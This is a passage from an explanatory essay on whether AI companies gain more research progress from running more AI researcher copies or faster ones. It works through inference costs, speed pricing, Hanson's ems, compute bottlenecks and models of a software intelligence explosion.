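minds. In the idea production function, research progress is proportional to s × N^λ, where λ measures how well research divides among more people. Substituting for N gives

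s × N^λ = C^λ × s^(1 − λγ).

If γ is below 1/λ, the exponent on s is positive, so fewer, faster minds make more progress. If γ is above 1/λ, a larger number of slower minds does.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5, so that the break-even value of γ is 2, and the available computing power can run 400 researchers at human speed. Their progress is proportional to the square root of 400, which is 20. If a researcher at double speed needs three times as much computing power, only 133 can run, but progress rises to 23. If each needs five times as much, only 80 can run, and progress falls to 18. Doubling the speed therefore increases progress if each researcher needs less than four times as much computing power.

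The next table applies this to an owner who gets a hundred times as many chips, again with λ at 0.5.

| Cost of running a mind at double speed | γ | Progress if the new chips make the same minds faster | Progress if they run more minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 22 times | 10 times |
| 4 times | 2 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 8 times | 3 | 4.6 times | 10 times |

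Yudkowsky's hundredfold gain appears only in the first row, where speed carries no premium.

Much ordinary work can be divided freely, so twice as many workers get twice as much done. For such work, λ is 1 and output is proportional to C × s^(1−γ). If γ is exactly 1, the split between more minds and faster ones doesn't affect output, but if γ is above 1, so that doubling a mind's speed more than doubles the computing power it needs, running more minds produces more. A company that answers customers' letters should therefore run its AI clerks at the cheapest speed, unless customers will pay for a quicker reply.

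The same can happen in research if experiments do not speed up with the researchers. Progress is then proportional to s^σ × N^λ, with σ below 1, and the break-even value of γ falls to σ/λ. If σ and λ are both 0.5, the break-even value is 1, so running more minds is better whenever speeding up a mind takes more than a proportional increase in computing power.

In practice γ varies with speed, because the first increases in speed take little extra computing power and later ones take a lot. The best speed is the one at which a further 1 percent of speed adds 1/λ percent to the computing power each mind needs. This speed depends on the hardware and on λ, but not on the total computing power available. If a company already runs its researchers at the best speed and then gets a hundred times as many chips, it does best to keep that speed and run a hundred times as many researchers. If λ is 0.5,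 its progress rises tenfold.

The answer changes if λ falls as the workforce grows. At Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, λ is zero. A company above the limit should stop running the surplus researchers and use their computing power to speed up the rest, however much each increase in speed takes.

### Why speed costs extra on today's chips

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before, so a single copy's work is serial. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out that reading from memory limits its speed, because the chips have to read all of the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) to produce each token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. One Nvidia H100 chip would need 42 milliseconds to read that much, so it could produce at most 24 tokens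 a second.

Each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for many conversations at once. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can serve about 300 conversations before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, running more copies of the model adds almost no time, because they all share one pass through the memory.

To make each copy faster, the operator can split the parameters among several chips, so that each chip reads only a part. But the chips then have to combine their results about 320 times for every token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B on G chips needs

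time per token = 42.4/G + 0.64 × (√G − 1) milliseconds.

The first term is reading time and the second is communication delay. The group still runs about 300 copies however many chips it has, so doubling the chips doubles the number used per copy.

| Chips in the group | Tokens per second for each copy | Change in speed from doubling the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | |
| 4 | 89 | +91% |
| 8 | 154 | +74% |
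| 16 | 219 | +42% |
| 32 | 232 | +6% |
| 64 | 194 | −16% |

An operator could instead use the extra chips to run a second group, doubling the number of copies. If λ is 0.5, that raises research progress by 41 percent. For research, larger groups are therefore clearly better up to 8 chips, going from 8 to 16 makes hardly any difference, and beyond 16 more copies are better. For ordinary work, a second group doubles output, so the best choice is groups of two chips, the fewest that can hold the model in memory.

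Past about 26 chips, adding more makes each copy slower. Larger models have a lower top speed. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that a model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed, so spending a budget on larger minds also makes them slower.

The table understates the cost of speed because the simple formula assumes that the network can carry any amount of data. Erdil's fuller model limits how much it can carry, so operators have to serve fewer conversations at a time to reach high speeds. If the calculation left out only delay, a provider could quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely. A copy that writes four times as many tokens an hour, at twice the cost per token, costs eight times as much to run, which corresponds to a γ of 1.5. Delay makes the true γ higher at high speeds.

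Doubling a chip's memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read from memory per second) shortens the time per token by at most about 20 percent. Erdil compares Nvidia's H100 with a chip from Groq that can read its memory about 24 times as fast. Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware.

This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because better chips have mostly not made minds proportionally faster. An H100 can do about eight times as many calculations a second as Nvidia's V100, which came out five years earlier. But in Erdil's model, the top speed of Llama 3 70B rises by only 45 percent, from 105 to 152 tokens a second. Suppose a company replaced every V100 with an H100, made its AI researchers 45 percent faster, and used the rest of the gain to run 5.5 times as many. If λ were 0.5, they would make progress about 3.4 times as fast. That is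 better than the 2.8-fold gain from only running more researchers, but well short of eightfold.

Software can also make speed cheaper. Speculative decoding uses parallel computing, which is plentiful, to increase serial speed. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. In Erdil's calculations, if the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafted tokens, Llama 3 70B becomes about two thirds faster at the same cost per token, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B becomes twice as fast.

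### What AI companies charge for speed

Customers can now buy the same model at two speeds. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's leading public model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A fast mode costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic says the quality is the same in both modes.

A price per token understates what it costs to keep a fast copy running, because the copy also gets through more tokens. Fable 5.2 in fast mode costs twice as much per token and uses 2.5 times as many tokens an hour, so each copy costs five times as much to run. In general, if speed rises by a factor k and the price per token by a factor m, then

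γ = 1 + ln m / ln k.

For Fable 5.2, this gives a γ of about 1.8. The premium was much higher nine months earlier, in February 2026. Anthropic's new fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 then cost up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold increase in speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

| | Price per token | Speed | Cost of running one copy | γ | Faster copies do more research if λ is below |
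|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6 times | 2.5 times | 15 times | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5 times | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Erdil's case without delay | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 1.5 | 0.67 |

At November's prices, a company could run 500 copies of Fable 5.2 at standard speed or 100 in fast mode for the same money. The fast copies would make 12 percent more progress if λ is 0.5, but 5 percent less if it is 0.6. Greenblatt's median estimate for AI companies was 0.55, which would make the two options about equally good, but nobody knows λ well enough to say which is better.

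This calculation favors speed in two ways. It assumes the full 2.5-fold speedup, but Anthropic promises only "up to" that much, and if the real gain were twofold, γ would be 2. It also ignores the time an AI researcher spends waiting for programs to run. If waiting takes up half of a project's time at standard speed, fast mode makes the project 1.43 times as fast instead of 2.5 times, and each copy costs 2.9 times as much to run. With λ at 0.5, spending the same money on more copies at standard speed would multiply progress by 1.7.

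The price of speed can also differ from the cost of providing it. A provider may charge more for speed because it has few chips to spare or because some customers will pay extra, so the fall in the premium since February does not show that the hardware has changed.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work in which a person is waiting for the answer, and standard speed for long tasks that an agent does by itself. So for now the company markets speed mainly as a way to save people time, and very little as a way to get through more generations of research, which is why Yudkowsky wants it.

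The speeds and prices that AI providers offered in 2024 give a rough idea of how much customers value speed. To match them, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed at which it arrives. In the research formula, the value of a token rises with s^((1−λ)/λ), so a cube corresponds to a λ of 0.25. If these customers had been running research projects, this would imply that they saw research as very hard to divide. But many were presumably people waiting for a chatbot, so the figure reflects how much people dislike waiting more than it reflects λ.

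Current models already write faster than the speed of human thought. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode as roughly 2.5 times that. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so the model runs at six times human speed, and at about 16 times in fast mode. But a model may need more tokens than a person to reach the same conclusion, so s could be lower.

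### How fast would Hanson's ems run?

Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running a brain emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed, so γ is about 1 in that range. If he is right, speed should be much cheaper for brain emulations.

*Scales*, the book's chapter on physical limits, explains where the figure of a million comes from. Signals travel along nerve fibres at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second, and on circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times as fast. A neuron takes about 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits can switch ten billion times in that period. A program that needed 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires would still run a million times as fast as the brain. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which cost stays nearly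 proportional to speed, and he notes that expensive energy or cooling would lower it.

Storage costs disrupt this proportionality only at extremely low speeds. In Hanson's middle estimate, reported by AI Impacts, storage costs as much as computing at a ten-billionth of human speed. An em running that slowly would need more than 300 years to experience one second. At human speed, storage would be a negligible part of the cost.

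If γ is 1 and λ is below 1, then under the research formula it is best to run minds at the highest speed the hardware can reach cheaply. Yet Hanson expects most working ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, a thousandth of that speed, because of whom they talk to, what they operate and how long their skills stay useful.

A conversation feels natural only if replies arrive within a normal reaction time, about a tenth of a second for a human. An em at speed 1,000 experiences a tenth of a second in a tenth of a millisecond, during which light travels 30 kilometres. Hanson therefore calculates that such ems can meet in virtual reality only within 15 kilometres of each other. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

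Even if hardware needs rise only in proportion to speed, a faster em has fewer colleagues within reach. Doubling an em's speed halves the distance over which it can talk normally. In a city of even density, that leaves a quarter as many colleagues, the same trade-off as with a γ of 2. For research that depends on live discussion, doubling the speed would then be worthwhile only if λ were below 0.5. *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, predicts that typical speeds will slowly decline during the em era, because the growing economy will build larger cities that signals take longer to cross.

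For physical work, a mind's speed should suit the machinery it controls. Small limbs naturally swing faster than large ones, so a faster mind is best matched with a smaller body. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. If it operated a full-sized crane, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for the crane to move.

Slow minds are also at a disadvantage when the economy changes quickly. Hanson expects ems that run much slower than 1,000 times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers are over. With the economy doubling every month, an em at 1,000 times human speed experiences 83 years between doublings, which is long enough to train for a job and work at it for decades. At human speed, the economy would double 60 times during a five-year training course, and the job would probably be gone by the end.

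Some jobs justify more speed than others. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one fast em can coordinate tasks that would otherwise need several ems and many meetings. A very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime on a single software system. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career would take 18 calendar days. Slower ems would each do fewer tasks but do them better.

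Because ems that work together need similar speeds, Hanson expects them to run at a few common speeds, each about eight times the one below. Faster ems would have higher status, so the speed groups would also form a class system.

### How employers already make this choice

Human employers face a small version of this problem when they trade working hours against salary and experience, as Hanson pointed out about Intel. He thinks a model without this trade-off "misses an awful lot".

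Overtime illustrates the break-even rule. If an engineer works 60 hours a week instead of 40 and earns time and a half for the extra hours, the laboratory pays 75 percent more for 50 percent more work, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.4. If λ is 0.5, spending the same money on more engineers would raise progress by only 32 percent, so overtime is better. But if tired engineers get only half as much done in the extra hours, overtime adds just 25 percent, and hiring is better.

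Digital minds need not get tired in this way, since an employer can speed up the whole mind instead of lengthening its week. They can also more easily have both speed and experience, because a digital engineer running at ten times human speed gains ten years of experience in one calendar year.

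## How much would more and faster AI researchers speed up AI research?

AI companies may be the first employers able to multiply both the number and the thinking speed of their researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen then. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets enough extra hardware to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate.

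Research labour rises 900-fold. If λ is 0.5 and experiments speed up as much as the researchers do, progress becomes about 164 times as fast (30 × √30). The five researchers expected a much smaller speedup.

| Researcher | Speed of one past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years of progress in 2 years, 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months |
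| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in under 4 months, 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Forethought puts the range at 2 to 20 times the usual pace. With 900 times the labour, a twofold gain implies a labour exponent of only 0.1, and a 20-fold gain implies 0.44. Researchers 1 and 5 thought the gain would be larger over longer periods, while researcher 4 thought it would shrink from tenfold over three years to about threefold over ten years.

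Most of them said they expected so little because experiments take time to run. To test a new training method, a company has to train a model with it, and on the same chips that takes just as long however fast its researchers think. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

The copies could use the chips better by avoiding bugs, stopping hopeless experiments early and testing ideas on small models first. Researcher 5 thought that removing all bugs would speed up experiments by 5 percent, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make experiments two to five times as fast. Tests on small models can mislead, however. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, an early language model, even though it works on the larger GPT-3.

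Davidson and Houlden noticed that the interviewees gave lower estimates for the total speed-up than their estimates for its parts implied. The interviewees' direct estimates of the total average fivefold, but multiplying their estimates for separate improvements gives 14-fold. Researcher 3 directly estimated a 20-fold speed-up, but multiplying even the lowest of that researcher's separate estimates gives 400-fold. Some of these improvements probably overlap, since choosing an experiment well leaves less to gain from stopping it early.

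The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks this sample best represents researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also raises the number and speed of AI researchers together, so the answers don't show how much each contributes. One researcher doubted that so many copies could divide up the work, because engineers have to review each other's code, a problem that would come only from the extra copies.

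### How scarce computing power caps the gain

Let E be the computing power available for experiments. Let L be research labour after allowing for crowding, so L = s × N^λ, and set both to 1 today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines the two inputs with equal weights:

pace of progress = (½ × L^((ε−1)/ε) + ½ × E^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1)).

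Here ε is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and computing power. When ε is 1, the formula becomes √(L × E), and enough labour can make up for any shortage. When ε is below 1, the two inputs are complements. If E stays at 1, even infinite labour then speeds up progress by at most

2^(ε/(1−ε)).

The table applies this to the 30-by-30 scenario, with λ at 0.5 and computing power for experiments held fixed.

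| ε | 30 times as many researchers | 30 times the speed | Both | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 4.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.2 times | 4.1 times | 6.9 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 5.5 times | 13 times | No limit |

The limit is the same for more minds and for faster ones, because both affect progress only through L. A shortage of computing power also makes the choice between them matter less. Multiplying speed by 30 gives 2.3 times as much progress as multiplying the number of researchers by 30 when ε is 1, but only 14 percent more when ε is 0.5. To raise the limit, the company needs more computing power or experiments that use less of it.

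### Attempts to estimate the elasticity

Epoch AI argued that a speed-up from software alone would soon run into this limit. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which in the formula above limits the speed-up to five to six times. The estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the wider economy would put the limit between just under 2 times and about 100 times.

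Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply labour by thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making workers faster or cleverer. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Very fast researchers might find such methods in days.

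Forethought also finds a limit below 10 implausible, given how much better AI companies could choose and run their experiments, and settles on an ε between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that the exact value in this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But this understates the difference, because with a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a 10-fold speed-up if ε is 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up if ε is 1.

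Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ε from wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries. If ε is 2, a company will buy 100 times as much of it per researcher, and computing will take a larger share of its budget. If ε is 0.5, the company will buy only about three times as much, and computing's share will fall. The four companies bought so much more computing power as it got cheaper that the estimate of ε came out at 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily replace computing power.

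But a bigger model may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. This gave an ε of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

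The data can't settle which estimate is right, partly because there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so it is hard to estimate the effect of changing it.

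Forethought has another reason to doubt that large experiments are the bottleneck. The number of large experiments that the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed. Better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs, at least for models of a given ability, so E could rise along with L even without more chips.

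### A company with slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much slower progress would be with fewer and slower researchers. They compare three imaginary AI companies, each with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
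|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everybody near today's best |

The automated company represents AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as humans, doing 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. If so, he argues, the automated company should make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects automation to make little difference would have to believe either that the slow company would do nearly as well as the normal one, or that today's researchers happen to work at about the speed beyond which going faster adds little.

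To allow for crowding, Greenblatt makes the slow company's workforce only 5 times smaller than the normal company's, but the automated company's 50 times larger. This treats λ as 0.7 for the smaller workforces and 0.3 for the larger ones. Ignoring differences in ability, effective labour then rises by a factor of about 160 from the slow company to the normal one, and again from the normal one to the automated one, mostly because of speed. If each increase speeds up progress 10- to 20-fold, the exponent on labour is between 0.45 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden use.

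The argument assumes that gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts, which may not be true if labour and computing power are complements. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat on a farm that has about the right amount of water for its land. With a hundredth of the water, the farm would produce much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. In Forethought's formula, when ε is 1, dividing labour by 160 makes progress 13 times slower and multiplying it by 160 makes it 13 times faster. When ε is 0.71, the same changes make progress 38 times slower or only 4 times faster. So someone who is sure the slow company would fail could still reasonably expect little from the automated one.

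Greenblatt replies that AI research has already worked with very different amounts of computing power, which grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before he wrote, so today's balance between researchers and chips is not special. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the bottleneck was the number of experiments near the largest size, which had not grown over that time. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because of the same disagreement.

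Humans may also spend much of a week just getting started, which would make the slow company look worse than a 50-fold cut in time alone would. Greenblatt suggests giving its staff two weeks instead, or ignoring the time spent getting started.

### When does progress keep accelerating?

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number and speed of AI researchers. But AI researchers would improve the software they run on, and the same chips could then run more of them or run them faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the strength of this feedback in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

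If r is above 1, each doubling of software adds more research labour than the next doubling needs, so progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days when r is 3, and 41, 55 and 74 days when r is 0.7. Even at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. These figures ignore the loss from crowding.

Forethought first explains the feedback with a simple example in which better software only allows more copies, all equally fast and able. For the estimates of r, it counts any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many copies. Davidson and Houlden do the same, so they have to convert faster and smarter copies into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. With crowding and scarce computing power included, r becomes

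r = λ × w / (1−φ),

where w is the exponent on research labour, with the computing power for experiments held fixed. Their middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for w and 0.25 for 1−φ, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes 97 percent as long as the one before.

A lower λ would not stop the acceleration, because Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r already includes the loss from crowding. They estimate r directly, by comparing the growth of software with the growth of research, and past research grew mainly because companies hired more people. With the same r, a different λ changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

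Making the researchers faster would avoid this loss, so λ would drop out of the formula. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the researchers' speed instead of their number, r would be 0.5/0.25, or 2, and each doubling of software would take 84 percent as long as the one before. But speed usually costs extra. Anthropic's November prices imply a γ of about 1.8, so doubling efficiency would increase speed by only about 47 percent, and r would be about 1.1, slightly lower than with more copies.

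The estimate of 1.2 depends on several adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models smarter, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger sets of chips to try new ideas on. They lower it again to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by the time AI can do the research.

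Without the adjustment for smarter models, the same calculation gives about 0.6, which means that more copies alone would not sustain the acceleration and progress would slow down. The result therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Davidson and Houlden treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a much larger deduction for scarce computing power. It attributes about two thirds of research to computing, which cuts returns to roughly a third and puts them below 1.

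Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. Their simulations start with a speed-up of between 2- and 32-fold. They also assume that software will reach its limit after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, though they admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

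Six years of progress at recent rates is roughly a million-fold increase in effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Greenblatt guesses that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably smarter. With λ at 0.6, the extra copies would raise effective labour 63-fold and the extra speed only fourfold. On this guess, the extra copies would contribute much more than the extra speed, despite the crowding, because their number would grow so much more.

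Retraining may also slow progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that once research output is high, the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains accumulate, because researchers benefit from an improvement only when it reaches the next model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the company uses part of its software progress to shorten training runs. The chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changed.

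### More copies need to be able to do more of the work

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that treating a smarter researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones has an odd implication, which is that enough first-year students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, how much research each unit of computing power can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Better efficiency works like adding more AI researchers.

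Increasing only the amount of AI labour, or only the share of tasks AI can do, soon stops helping. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. If AI can do half of all tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because humans still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI can do every task but the company can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, output only doubles.

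Progress therefore accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to efficiency and to capability are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return to capability at 3.45, using the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the return to efficiency at 1.07. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.6 to 8.2 for capability, 0.45 to 2.5 for efficiency), and both returns are high enough in 49 percent of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome more than all the other inputs combined.

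Because the return to efficiency is so close to 1, it could matter a great deal whether the gains go into number or speed. Tadepalli's model applies the same λ to both. If λ is 0.5 and speed carries no premium, putting the gains into speed would double the return to about 2.1. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it would lower the return whether the gains went into number or speed.

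### Feedback between fields

AI researchers could also work on better chips, and more chips would let companies run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to several fields of research, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. It also adds an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

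Fields that would each slow down on their own can accelerate together. Suppose each doubling of total research produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip power. Progress in either one alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. But the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip power, so it doubles 1.2 times and progress accelerates. The effect would be the same if the company used the gains to run faster researchers at no extra cost. This example ignores the time it takes to manufacture new chips.

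In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, and set the remaining values to match recent trends in AI. The economy reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this, as long as automation spreads to them fast enough. Infinite output is impossible, so the result is best read as growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

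Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds for each loop, drawing on mathematical work by two of the same economists. It puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. The loop that depends most on factories is therefore the most likely to keep going, though building factories takes longer than rewriting software. These odds are judgements, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists as future work measuring whether the condition for acceleration holds once economic feedback is included.

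### How AI is already changing AI research

AI companies already use their own models for research, often before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company was using internal tools to create around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Anthropic's security engineers said that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, helped them solve certain problems three times as fast.

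These examples describe selected tasks, and a faster task doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. One study found that AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases. The direct effect on training speed can also be small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent.

Models have improved considerably since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. Tadepalli cites METR data showing that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled every four to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. Tadepalli also notes that AI companies now report that AI is speeding up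 their research, but each uses different statistics, so the reports are hard to compare or use in a forecast.

The increase in the length of tasks that AI can do shows how quickly capability is growing, but not how much research speeds up when thousands of copies share the same chips. Experts at Toner's workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same evidence differently.

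Controlled experiments would be more informative. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, which would help show how far labour can replace computing power. A company using AI researchers could also vary their number and speed separately. It could give some teams ten times as many copies, others copies that run twice as fast, and others more chips for experiments, then compare how much each team improves the same model in a month.
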